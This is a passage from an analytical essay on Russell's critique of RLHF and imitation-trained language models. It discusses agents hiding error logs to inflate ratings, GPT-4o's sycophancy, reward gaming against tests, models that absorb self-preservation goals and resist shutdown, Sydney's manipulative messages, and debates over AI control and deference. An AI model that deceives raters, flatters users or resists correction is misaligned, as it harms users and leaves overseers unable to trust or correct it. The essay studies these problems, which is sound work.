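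Shah himself distinguished how engineers train a system from how the trained system behaves. He said that learning from human feedback could produce a system that acts as either an assistant or a reward learner. The derivation therefore shows that RLHF's objective does not by itself reward a model for acting on its uncertainty, but not that every model trained with RLHF ignores that uncertainty. Researchers would have to measure whether trained assistants ask questions anyway.

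### Rewarding approval instead of benefit

The assistance game pays the robot according to what people actually want, whether or not they notice what it has done. RLHF pays the model according to people's judgements, and Lang and colleagues studied what happens when those people see only part of the events. In their model, a person sees some evidence $o(\tau)$ of what happened, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B$ about the rest. She then compares courses of events by how good she believes they were. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF learns the reward that events appear to have,

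$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau' \sim B(\cdot \mid o(\tau))}\big[G(\tau')\big],$$

where $G$ is the true reward.

One of their examples is an agent that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages. If the log contains no message about CUDA, the user cannot tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failed one. Suppose that the installation succeeds half the time, and that a success is worth 10, skipping the installation 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. If the user thinks a log with no CUDA message has only a 10 per cent chance of hiding a failure, she values a hidden failure at −0.6.

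| Agent's choice | True average value | Average value as it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Install with errors visible | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install with errors hidden | 2.0 | 4.7 |

RLHF would teach this agent to hide its errors. Making the user more suspicious would help only if she believed that more than five in six silent logs concealed a failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the agent scores better by making people overestimate it. They call the opposite problem overjustification, where the agent gives up real value to stop people from underestimating it. In another example, an installer prints nothing when it succeeds, and the user would rather not read a long log. If she tends to assume that silence means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to produce the long log anyway. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving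 how hard he has worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Their main theorem applies when events fully determine what the person sees. If RLHF rates a policy as optimal when it is not, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly optimal policy that RLHF does not rate as optimal. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more of the same kind would not help. By their analysis, direct preference optimisation has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. The theorem gives no estimate of how often such policies arise in practice.

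Part of the problem is that standard RLHF assumes the person has seen everything. Lang and colleagues tried giving the learning algorithm information about what the person could see and what she would believe. This corrected version found the best policy in three of four small simulated tests that standard RLHF had failed, though they attributed one success to luck. They used a simulated person whose beliefs they knew exactly, and nobody would have that knowledge of a real rater.

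Even with this correction, the comparisons may not determine the reward function. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden errors, so we cannot learn from the comparisons how much the person values each case separately. Many reward functions then fit the data equally well, and some would lead to bad behaviour. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for algorithms that act conservatively given the remaining uncertainty. A single frozen reward model cannot do this, because fitting it picks one of those functions and discards the rest.

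A well-known case of a model trained to please people is a 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI released the update on 25 April, and the new version endorsed harmful ideas. Four days later, OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had returned to an earlier version because the update was "overly flattering or agreeable". It explained that it trains its models partly on signals from users, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this time it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes OpenAI's description of the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

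The episode fits the criticism well, because OpenAI itself blamed the weight it had given to people's immediate reactions. It is weaker evidence against reward modelling in general, since the company also said it would change how it collected feedback and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction would still measure how people feel about the product, but flattery might score worse on it.

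*TI pioneer*, an interview with Russell by Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, opens with a summary of his views. According to the summary, reinforcement learning has trained chatbots to please their users, even with false answers. The remedy it describes is a system that is never completely certain of its objective and that, when it lacks knowledge, puts the interests of all humanity ahead of those of a single user.

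Uncertainty could reduce flattery if the system treated approval as evidence that it had helped. Suppose half of all answers help the user, whether they are honest or flattering. Users give a thumbs-up to 80 per cent of honest answers that helped, 40 per cent of honest answers that did not, and 90 per cent of flattering answers whether or not they helped. A system that maximises approval will flatter, because flattery gets 90 per cent approval and honesty gets 60. A system designed to work out whether it helped would learn from a thumbs-up on an honest answer, which raises the chance that the answer helped from 50 to 67 per cent, but would learn nothing from one on a flattering answer. To do this, the system has to know these percentages, at least roughly. If it wrongly believed that flattery did not affect ratings, it could be as uncertain about its objective as Russell wants and still learn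 to flatter.

### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers have used widely since 2025, removes the rater's impression from part of the training. A program checks the answer and returns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The program might compare a number with the known solution to a mathematics problem or run tests on code. Hiding an error message from a reader does not help the code pass those tests. For such tasks, the method therefore answers much of the worry about approval.

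Training a language model with a checking program also moves closer to the standard model. A reward model at least uses people's choices to estimate what they want, and engineers can retrain it on new choices. The checking program is a reward function that somebody wrote, and the language model learns to satisfy it. Wherever the tests differ from what the user wants, so does the objective. Suppose a user asks for code that removes duplicate names from a guest list, and the tests check only that each name appears once. Code that also scrambles the order of the guests earns full reward, though a human rater might have noticed the problem.

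Russell would accept a fixed objective for tasks whose objective people can state completely, such as a mathematics problem with one correct answer. Most programming tasks do not meet that condition, because users also care whether the code is readable, safe and easy to change.

Laidlaw and colleagues outline a different use for the same tests. They would train language models in assistance games, in which messages count as actions and a second language model plays the user. For programming, the tests would stand for $\theta$, the goal that the assistant cannot see. The assistant could ask the simulated user about the task over several turns, and would receive its reward at the end if the code passed. If some of the tests were hidden from the user too, the assistant would have a reason to look for bugs that the user had missed. In ordinary training on verifiable rewards, nobody in the episode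 knows what the tests require, so the model can only learn to guess what test writers usually have in mind.

Under this proposal, the assistant would be uncertain about the user's task but would still train against a fixed scorer. For tasks that tests cannot check, Laidlaw and colleagues would use another language model to judge whether the assistant had completed the task, and the assistant could learn to exploit that judge's mistakes.

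Verifiable rewards have not fully replaced human judgement, since even DeepSeek R1's last round of training relied partly on reward models. The shift towards fixed objectives is therefore clearest in mathematics and programming, and weaker in advice, conversation and writing.

### Whether new rounds of feedback reopen the objective

Defenders of RLHF reply that people can correct the objective each time developers collect new judgements and train the next model. Dragan and He (2020), in *Assistive Robust Reward Design*, describe the same cycle for hand-written rewards. Designers write a reward function, test the system, find a fault and write version 2.0, then version 3.0, but each system treats its version as "set in stone".

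New rounds of human feedback fix some errors, as the 2017 experiments showed. If a model learns to earn high scores with answers that people dislike, raters in the next round can mark those answers down.

In the letter example, more rounds of training improve the estimate of what people want on average, but they don't reveal what a particular user wants. Suppose 10,000 users ask for letters, nothing in their requests reveals which style they want, and raters give no credit for questions. The first model writes formal letters and pleases 6,000 of them. The company collects more comparisons, trains a second model, and learns more precisely that 60 per cent of people prefer formal letters. The second model still writes formal letters, and so does the tenth. Asking would have been worth 9,000 in every round.

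Shah and his colleagues considered a faster version of the reply because people often suggested it. In this version, a robot alternates between, say, ten steps of learning about the reward and ten steps of acting. Shah told TalkRL that this does not work because the two modules still do not communicate. In the kitchen example, the robot's plan while acting does not depend on what it will learn later, so it may finish an apple pie because apple is the most likely choice, when it should have stopped after making the crust. While learning, it cannot tell which questions will matter for its later actions.

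Repeated rounds of training also give the machine no reason to accept correction. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, a machine that takes its current objective as final gains nothing by letting people replace that objective. The next round happens because developers decide to run it and the model does not stop them. That works as long as people can easily withdraw and retrain the system, a condition that Wiener thought might not hold for capable machines.

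OpenAI could still withdraw its GPT-4o update in 2025, and it acted within days. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that users quickly noticed the excessive flattery, and that OpenAI concluded it should test for personality problems as it would for any safety risk. The objective was open to revision in the sense that defenders mean, but OpenAI could revise it because the fault was easy to see. If an agent had instead been hiding its error messages, raters who saw only the logs would have rewarded this behaviour again in the next round.

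## Russell's case that imitation gives language models human goals of their own

Russell's criticism of language models mostly concerns an earlier stage of training, when engineers teach a network to imitate human text. People write to get things they want, and Russell argues that a network that learns to write as they do will probably pick up their goals and pursue them for itself. If he is right, then before contractors rate any of its answers, a model may already have objectives that nobody chose.

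He developed this argument after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Until then he had warned mainly about objectives that people state badly.

### From human text to human goals

Russell set out the argument most fully in July 2023, in written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, which his research centre published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). He treats every word a person writes as a decision to use that word in that context, and pretraining teaches the model to reproduce such decisions. But people choose words to serve larger goals, such as keeping readers' attention, winning votes or persuading someone to marry them. Russell expects a model to learn each goal as a "mode" of writing, just as a multilingual model learns a mode for each language even when its training data mixes them. Once something in a conversation triggers a mode,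 the model tends to choose words that serve that goal.

We can write this idea as a probability. Let $g$ be the goal of whoever is writing and $x_{<t}$ the text so far. A good prediction of the next word $x_t$ averages over the goals that the writer might have:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_g P(g \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, g).$$

The first factor is the probability of each goal given the text so far, and the second is the probability that someone with that goal would write the word next. A network that predicts well will behave roughly as if it made this calculation, even if it doesn't do so explicitly.

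Suppose a model gives a 1 per cent chance that the character it is writing wants to win someone's love, and suppose such a character is ten times as likely as any other to say each affectionate line. One affectionate line raises the chance to 9 per cent, two raise it to 50 per cent and three to 91 per cent. The model's own lines become part of the text it reads next, so writing in one mode can make it more likely to continue in that mode.

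Russell's example is a conversation between the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose and Sydney, a pre-release version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Sydney wrote pages declaring love for Roose and urging him to leave his wife, and it kept returning to the subject when he tried to discuss garden rakes. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts. Russell added that a model's goals need not be consistent, because millions of people with different purposes wrote its training text. The same model might try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

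In *AI*, a July 2024 talk at a meeting organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, Russell (2024) gave a reason to expect goals inside the network. He appealed to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, and argued that a system trained to imitate another that has goals will probably contain something like the process that produced the behaviour. Suppose a woman walks to the same station from 50 addresses, making ten turns each time. An imitator could store all 500 turns, but it would have no route for a 51st address. Storing a map and her destination would take less memory and let it predict her route from anywhere.

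The argument also depends on Russell's claim in the talk that language models would try to achieve human goals for themselves instead of helping people achieve them. He called a wish to marry "a perfectly normal human goal, but a perfectly deviant machine goal".

### Common and indexical goals

In the April 2023 lecture that New Savanna transcribed, Russell said that whether imitating people could align machines with them by accident depends on the type of goal. Painting a wall and mitigating climate change are common goals, which are satisfied whoever achieves them. If a robot copies someone's goal of having a wall painted, painting it satisfies both their goals.

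An indexical goal refers to whoever holds it. When Russell wants to drink coffee, a robot can help by making him a cup. If the robot holds the goal "I want to drink coffee", then "I" refers to the robot, and it will aim to drink the coffee itself, which doesn't help Russell.

| Human goal | What a machine does if it copies the goal for itself | What a machine does if it helps the person |
|---|---|---|
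| Have the wall painted | Paints the wall | Paints the wall |
| Drink coffee | Tries to get coffee | Makes the person coffee |
| Stay alive | Resists shutdown | Protects the person's life |
| Gain power | Seeks power | Helps the person run for office |

A robot that wanted coffee would be a nuisance, but one that wanted survival or power could come into direct conflict with people. Russell's extreme example is the goal of ruling the universe, where it matters a great deal whether a person or a robot succeeds. He concluded that learning indexical goals becomes arbitrarily bad as systems grow more capable, and that people unfortunately have many such goals.

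Common goals can also be dangerous if a machine copies them incompletely. Russell gave climate change as an example of a common goal in 2023, but in the 2024 talk he illustrated the King Midas problem with a machine that prevents climate change by eliminating humanity. People who want to stop climate change also want humanity to survive, so a machine that copied only the first wish would have a badly stated objective. Indexical goals, by contrast, make imitation dangerous even when the machine copies them perfectly.

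### How Russell's claims became firmer

In 2023 Russell presented goal absorption as a possibility. In the April lecture, he described what would follow if systems were learning indexical goals. In a CNN interview that May, *The amazing and frightening potential of AI* (2023), he said that nobody knew whether language models had learned internal goals or what those goals might be. In his Senate testimony in July, he still said that models "may" be forming their own objectives. By July 2024, he was telling his audience that large language models were going to have goals inside them.

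By 2026 Russell was saying that AI systems had already begun to absorb human goals. In *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*, a February interview by Amitabh Sinha for the Indian Express, he says that the systems "are acquiring these human-like objectives" and hold them for themselves. He singled out the desire to survive, which drives much of human behaviour. The coffee-fetching robot in his earlier example resisted shutdown only to finish its task. In his newer explanation, the machine copies the desire to survive directly from people, so it could resist shutdown even with no task to finish.

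Russell also connected imitation with unemployment. According to Lrytas' *Ekspertas* (2026), he told an interviewer at an AI summit in New Delhi that developers were building imitators of humans, so the natural use for them was to replace people.

In November 2026, Russell described the shift to imitating humans as a turning point in the history of AI. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* reports him saying that from the late 1950s until about 2020, researchers had tried to create rational behaviour, meaning actions likely to serve one's own interests. He said the field then began producing "imitation humans", which would probably share the objectives of the people who wrote the data, such as getting rich, staying alive and gaining power. He now said "we know for a fact" that AI systems have a strong self-preservation instinct, citing experiments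 in which they faced shutdown.

Russell's argument from imitation had changed little since 2023, so his greater confidence depends mainly on those experiments. Hindustan Times' *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct*, another report of the same event, quotes him as saying that AI systems have objectives of their own and that they go along with human misbehaviour, such as a request to carry out a cyberattack. A system could do both, but willingness to serve whoever asks fits his 2023 account of modes better than it fits a single lasting goal.

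### A different problem from the fixed objective

In the 2024 talk Russell said large language models "are not optimizing a fixed objective", so his older criticism does not directly apply to them. Pretraining minimises a fixed loss that measures how well the network predicts text, but the finished model is not necessarily trying to achieve a low loss when it talks to a user. Russell nevertheless said the situation had become worse.

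Russell said in his Senate testimony that one reason is that nobody knows what the models' objectives are, so their designers cannot correct them. The designers of the dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner can read its reward function and correct the mistake. In the 2024 talk, he adds that imitation inherently produces unsuitable goals. A more complete objective makes the King Midas problem less severe, but a model that imitated people more accurately would still imitate their desire for power.

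Uncertainty about the objective does not solve this problem on its own. In the off-switch game, the human allowed the action with probability 0.6. If the robot has a goal of its own, and the action is worth 10 to that goal whether or not it helps the human, then acting at once is worth 10. Deferring is worth only 6, because the human blocks the action 40 per cent of the time. If the robot is instead unsure, and the action could be worth anything from −5 to +25 to its goal with an average of 10, the two values stay the same, because the robot learns nothing from the human's decision about how much the action is worth to it. Uncertainty leads to deference only when the robot is uncertain about the human's goal and that goal determines the robot's payoff.

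The new criticism therefore concerns the requirement that a machine pursue the human's objective, whereas the older one concerned machines that treat an incomplete objective as final. A current model could have both problems. Russell's remark about fixed objectives fits pretraining best, since the reinforcement learning that follows does optimise a fixed score.

Russell still makes the older criticism too. He admitted to ERR in November 2026 that he had missed the problem when he wrote the first edition of his textbook, published in 1994, even though the book discussed an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner that illustrated it.

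### Why Russell regrets the word "alignment"

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dropped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that the model was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell said in an October interview with The Information, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian report on the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell also said that he had first used the term "alignment" for AI's goals in 2014 and now regretted it.

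Russell thinks the word leads people to believe that the only solution is a machine that matches people perfectly, knows exactly what they want and helps them get it, which he considers unattainable. He also repeated his 2023 objection that the word suggests a one-time procedure. His proposal has always assumed that machines will never fully know human preferences, so calling a perfect match unattainable does not mean giving up on making AI beneficial, though The Information's headline could suggest that he had.

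Indexical goals, such as wanting coffee for oneself, are another reason to distrust the word. A robot that has copied this goal from a person has a goal that matches the person's, but the two will compete when there isn't enough coffee for both.

Russell still defended assistance games in the 2024 talk. He said machines that solve these games defer to people and change only the parts of the world they are sure people want changed. He thought researchers could prove, under certain assumptions, that people would be happy with the result. He also suggested that many such machines serving many people would cooperate, though nobody had yet stated this formally or proved it. He acknowledged that researchers still had to account for people's irrational behavior, and that assistance games were some distance from replacing ChatGPT or Gemini.

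In theory, an AI in an assistance game has no goals absorbed from humans, because it and the human share the same payoff. But Laidlaw and colleagues propose training an existing language model in assistance games, and that model would already have learned from human text. If Russell is right about pretraining, it might have goals of its own before this training starts. In the talk he rejected the whole idea of making a finished AI system safe, comparing it to being asked to make an alien spaceship safe after it lands. He wants designers to build safety in from the start.

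### Whether predicting a goal means having it

On the simulator view of language models, a network that predicts text has to represent a character's goals to write the character's next line, but it need not have those goals itself, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone.

Occam's razor supports this reply as much as it supports Russell. The woman in the earlier example always walked to the same station, so the simplest model of her contained one destination. Pretraining text comes from millions of people whose goals conflict. The simplest model of all that text would probably contain a general method for working out what each writer wants, and no single goal of its own. Russell's own modes, which depend on the conversation, fit this description. A robot in an assistance game also needs to infer people's goals, but it uses what it infers to help them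 instead of continuing their text. The simplicity argument is therefore good evidence that language models represent human goals, but much weaker evidence that they adopt them.

One defence of Russell is that a prediction becomes an action once developers connect a model to email or a bank account. If the model writes as a character who fears death, it may send a threatening message, as that character would, and the recipient is threatened whether the fear belongs to the model or to the character. The distinction matters more over time, because a simulated goal should disappear when the prompt changes, while a model with its own goal would pursue it from one conversation to the next and might conceal it.

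Some researchers regard imitation as a source of safety. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes using models to predict what people would write, and says that training a model to imitate people would have many of the same safety benefits, provided that the people are safe. It also finds no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it copies. A person with ordinary ambitions and abilities is a familiar risk, so Russell's warning about highly capable systems depends partly on something other than imitation making them that capable. Reinforcement learning could do so, since it rewards success whether or not a person would have done the task the same way.

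Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action the demonstrator might take and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator for help. Suppose one plausible model of the demonstrator gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives each 0.5. A cautious imitator could use the lower figure for each, taking A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3, and asking for help with the remaining 0.2. The design is meant to make events unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator had been acting, and the need to ask falls rapidly as the imitator learns. Such an imitator could copy a person who had indexical goals and still cause little more harm than that person would have.

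Ordinary pretraining has no such safeguard, and people wrote the training text in circumstances very different from a deployed model's. For example, none of them had an engineer about to shut them down. A model that did exactly what a person would do in that position might well resist, so even accurate imitation could be dangerous.

Another reply to Russell is that in supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates people playing a helpful assistant, so the goal behind the text is to help the user. The contractors who write the answers also want to be paid, but that barely shows in them. Russell told ERR that the broader aim of this later training is to make the system act in people's interests.

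Fine-tuning may remove the other modes or only make them less likely. Suppose it cuts the starting chance of the romantic mode from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Three affectionate lines would then raise the chance to only 9 per cent, but five would bring it back to 91. In his testimony, Russell likewise said that RLHF reduces the frequency of bad answers without eliminating them, and he called such methods "highly porous". He saw no obvious way to fix the problems that come from imitating humans, except to abandon the idea that language models in their present form are a good route to general-purpose AI.

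## The case that language models made explicit uncertainty unnecessary

Russell wanted machines to be uncertain about their objective because nobody could write down everything people care about. More optimistic researchers think training on human text solves this problem. They argue that a model trained on a large share of human writing already has a detailed picture of what people value, so a developer can state the objective in ordinary words and rely on the model to fill in what the words leave out. Russell fears that language models absorb unwanted goals from that text.

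Their argument also bears on a difficulty in Russell's own proposal, which relies on human behaviour as evidence of what people want.

### Separating goals from mistakes

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a game to IBM's Deep Blue computer. He presumably wanted to win and made mistakes, but his moves would fit equally well if he had wanted to lose and played skilfully to do so.

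Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's preferences. They model a person as a hidden reward function $R$ and a hidden planner $p$, which contains all the person's skills and biases and turns a reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so even someone who could predict everything a person will ever do could not rule out any reward function. Three of the possible pairs of planner and reward function are absurd but fit any behaviour perfectly.

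| Explanation | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| The person wants nothing | Produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| The person never errs | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| The person always errs | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

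Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and found that preferring the simplest makes matters worse. Given the policy, a few more lines of code produce any of the three explanations in the table, so they are among the shortest available. Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured, based on qualitative arguments, that a realistic account has to be longer because it must record how strongly each bias affects each decision. For example, experiments have shown that irrelevant numbers change what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also proved that reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function gives an explanation of about the same length, so simplicity cannot distinguish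 a person's goals from their exact opposite.

More evidence doesn't help, as a small calculation shows. Suppose an observer thinks a player is equally likely to want to win or to lose. A competent player chooses a move that serves his goal 90 per cent of the time, and a backwards player does so 10 per cent of the time. If the observer also thinks the player is equally likely to be competent or backwards, a thousand strong moves leave the chance that he wants to win at 50 per cent. If the observer starts out 99 per cent sure that the player is competent, the same moves raise the chance that he wants to win to 99 per cent. Further moves cannot raise it any higher, because they don't reveal whether the player is competent.

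Armstrong and Mindermann call beliefs of this kind normative assumptions. They infer that people share them, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Assistance games also need these assumptions, because a robot that thought its owner was as likely to choose wrongly as correctly would have no more reason to wait for her decision than for a random one.

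### Language models as a source of the missing assumptions

Russell questioned whether the result mattered in practice. He pointed to a game that Kasparov won against Deep Blue in 1997, and said it would be ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov had tried to lose and failed. Armstrong agreed about Kasparov, but replied that he had tried to lose at chess to his young daughter, to encourage her, and had sometimes failed because she missed the opening he left. An observer can tell the two cases apart only by understanding how a public match for $700,000 differs from a game with a child, and a machine that learns only from moves lacks that understanding.

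Armstrong later argued that language models do have it, because human text is full of people explaining one another's motives. He told GPT-3 that Kasparov had made an inferior queen move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did. When Armstrong changed the opponent to a young daughter whom Kasparov was trying to encourage, GPT-3 answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game.

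The theorem still holds, since the assumptions come from people and not from behaviour alone. In the chess calculation, the language model supplies the 99 per cent. Armstrong cautioned that learning how people use a phrase such as "human flourishing" may not connect the phrase to the right things in the world, and that the model would have to extend such ideas to situations nobody has yet written about. A reader who repeated the test found that a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback gave the same sensible answers, while the original version gave a wide range of unhelpful ones.

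Armstrong's argument helps Russell's proposal at least as much as it threatens it. A robot in an assistance game needs a model of how people's choices reflect their wishes, and a language model could provide one. Knowing about people in general also doesn't settle what a particular person wants. GPT-3 might be able to list every common reason for baking a pie and still need Alice to say which filling she would like. Uncertainty has become unnecessary only if what a model has learned about values in general, together with what the user says, is good enough to act on.

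### Barnett's argument and MIRI's reply

Barnett (2023) made a version of that claim in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He was writing about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares illustrated the danger with *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares explained that the broom's objective left out many things Mickey cared about.

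Barnett divided the problem in two. Developers need a function that values outcomes about as accurately as an ordinary person would, and they need an AI that cares about maximising it. He argued that MIRI had expected both to be hard, and that GPT-4 had come close to providing the first. GPT-4 usually gives a reasonable answer when asked whether a described outcome is good. It also tends to do what people mean when their words are imprecise, so he did not expect similar systems to flood the room by following an instruction too literally. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that the second problem was solved.

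In the discussion under Barnett's essay, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. The hard part, he said, was getting human values into its preferences. He compared good predictions of human values to low-friction ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, useful but no solution to the main problem. Barnett answered that developers could now extract AI's understanding of human values in a usable form, well before superintelligence. He said he had never accused MIRI of expecting AI to misunderstand people.

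The discussion then turned to how such a function could be used. Someone on MIRI's side objected that a program could also call a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good, which nobody thinks would solve alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slower than the AI and lacks the context, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes the decisions.

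How much a good judge of outcomes helps depends on where the plans come from. Suppose a judge approves every good plan and one in a thousand bad plans. If a search program generates a million random plans and only 100 are good, the judge approves those 100 and about 1,000 bad ones, so about 91 per cent of the approved plans are bad. If a model trained on human text proposes a million plans and 900,000 are good, the judge approves only about 100 bad ones, which is about one in 9,000 of the plans it approves. Barnett's argument is more convincing for the second system. A program that searches widely for whatever scores best will find the judge's mistakes, just as a language model can exploit a reward model.

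The two sides also seem to have meant different things by human values. Barnett meant the judgements ordinary people make when asked, while some of MIRI's defenders meant what people would want after much longer reflection and better information, which nobody can learn by asking GPT-4. Barnett thought this higher standard was unreasonable and inconsistent with MIRI's own examples, in which the machine fails at something any adult would get right.

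It is also unclear how anyone could tell whether a model only predicts what people want or is motivated by it. One participant asked what people knew about GPT-4's inner workings that would let them say confidently that it only predicts. Vojta Kovařík, who shared MIRI's view of the main problem, accepted that current models care about people's preferences, but doubted that they would keep doing so under much stronger optimisation. He said he would be more optimistic if developers could, without separate filters, make models that users could not trick into breaking their rules.

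### Belrose and Pope on controlling AI

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope went further in *AI is easy to control* (2023), putting the chance that AI would cause human extinction at about 1 per cent. *The conscience of AI*, Oregon State University's profile of Pope as a doctoral student there, gives his own estimate as less than 1 per cent.

Belrose and Pope based their argument on the access developers have to a neural network. Parents and teachers can influence a child's brain only from outside, through examples, rewards and punishments, yet most children turn out reasonably kind. Developers can read and directly adjust every parameter of a network. They usually do this with gradient descent, which changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the training loss. Belrose and Pope expected this to remove hidden plots, because circuitry used to plan a murder could improve the model's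 performance more if it were used for something else.

*AI is easy to control* also argued that human values are easy to learn. In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, written after skimming the essay, Soares (2023) objected that this argument confuses an AI that can work out what people want with one that cares. He compared the essay's evidence to observing that squirrels bred for reproduction reproduce well. Humans also evolved to reproduce, but later invented birth control. Similarly, an AI might care about things that match people's wishes during training but differ from them once it is more capable.

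In the comments, Pope replied that Soares had misread the claim. He and Belrose had meant that a network can easily predict human values and also connect them to its decisions. He argued that networks should therefore adopt human values before they become capable enough to destroy civilisation. He also rejected the comparison with evolution because it works by a different process from gradient descent.

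If Pope is right about this order, Russell's proposal loses much of its purpose. Developers would not need a machine that defers because it doubts its objective, since the machine's objective would already be good enough by the time deference mattered. But Pope's claim is about what happens inside networks during training, so a model's good behaviour is only indirect evidence for it. Soares also expects models to behave well until they have real opportunities to subvert people.

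Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, found many of their claims plausible for systems trained like current language models, but he found some pessimistic arguments equally plausible. He expected powerful AI to work more like a brain, with desires learned from rewards and kept separate from its predictions. People can hold a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it, so he doubted that training would reliably remove a hidden plan from such a system. Belrose replied that the original argument covered any AI that developers align by adjusting its parameters directly. Byrnes also pointed out that an easy method of control doesn't protect people from developers who choose not to use it.

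To counter such optimism, MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes a 2023 OpenAI statement by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who then led the company's work on aligning superintelligence. They wrote that methods such as RLHF depend on people being able to supervise the AI, which they did not expect to be possible with systems much smarter than humans.

### Objectives written in prose

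Developers now do much of what the optimists proposed. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, its language model, which describes in ordinary English the character and priorities the company wants Claude to have. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, does the same for OpenAI's models. Both companies use the documents in training, so the text influences the models' parameters as well as informing the public.

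Such a document works only for a machine that already understands words such as "harm" and "honest" roughly as people do. It would be useless to the robot vacuum cleaner, which needs a number for every outcome. Anthropic openly relies on this understanding. In its constitution, it mostly explains its reasons and asks the model to use judgement, and it keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions for extreme cases such as helping to build weapons of mass destruction.

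Both documents instruct the model to handle unclear requests much as an assistance-game robot would. The constitution tells Claude to read a request neither too literally nor too freely, to consider the person's underlying goal and unstated standards, and to ask when the request is truly ambiguous. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec tell the model to weigh the inconvenience of asking against the harm of guessing wrong, as in the earlier example of the formal and casual letters. The model is supposed to be uncertain about the user, but this uncertainty is part of an instruction, and the training method doesn't guarantee that the model uses it in its calculations. Experiments are needed to find out whether models follow the instruction.

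In the off-switch game, the robot lets people stop it because it is unsure what they want. The Model Spec instead forbids the model to adopt goals of its own, such as preserving itself or avoiding shutdown. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude object to an instruction and decline to take part, but tells it not to undermine legitimate oversight by lying, sabotage or escape. It says this should take priority over Claude's wider ethical judgement, even if Claude is confident that resisting would be right. Anthropic's reason is that its training is imperfect, so Claude might have bad values without knowing it, and people cannot yet check whether it does.

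Here, the developer's uncertainty about the model justifies deference. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that training has given a model harmful values. If the model always accepts correction, people will sometimes stop a good model from doing something useful, a loss of 1 unit. If it never accepts correction, a harmful model will cause a loss of 100. The average loss is then 0.95 if the model accepts correction and 5 if it refuses, so the developer wants a model that accepts. If the model were certain that its own values were good, its calculation would include only the loss of 1, and it would have no reason of its own to accept.

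Anthropic tries to close this gap by explaining its position to Claude and hoping that Claude will agree. A model that believed the 5 per cent applied to itself would have a reason to defer similar to Russell's, except that it would be unsure whether its own values were good, rather than what people want. Anthropic does not want Claude's acceptance of oversight to depend on that reasoning, because a model with bad values might reason its way out of deferring. Claude's commitment to oversight therefore has to come from training, and the 5 per cent is Anthropic's doubt about whether that same training worked.

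## The case that uncertainty about preferences never secured control

Some critics think Russell's proposal was already unsound before anyone trained a language model on human ratings. They argue that a machine uncertain about human preferences could escape human control even if engineers built it exactly as he describes. Uncertainty gives the machine a reason to be corrigible, which means letting people correct it or switch it off, but in their view this reason is temporary and depends on assumptions that designers cannot guarantee. Others object that preferences are the wrong thing for a machine to serve.

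### Fully updated deference

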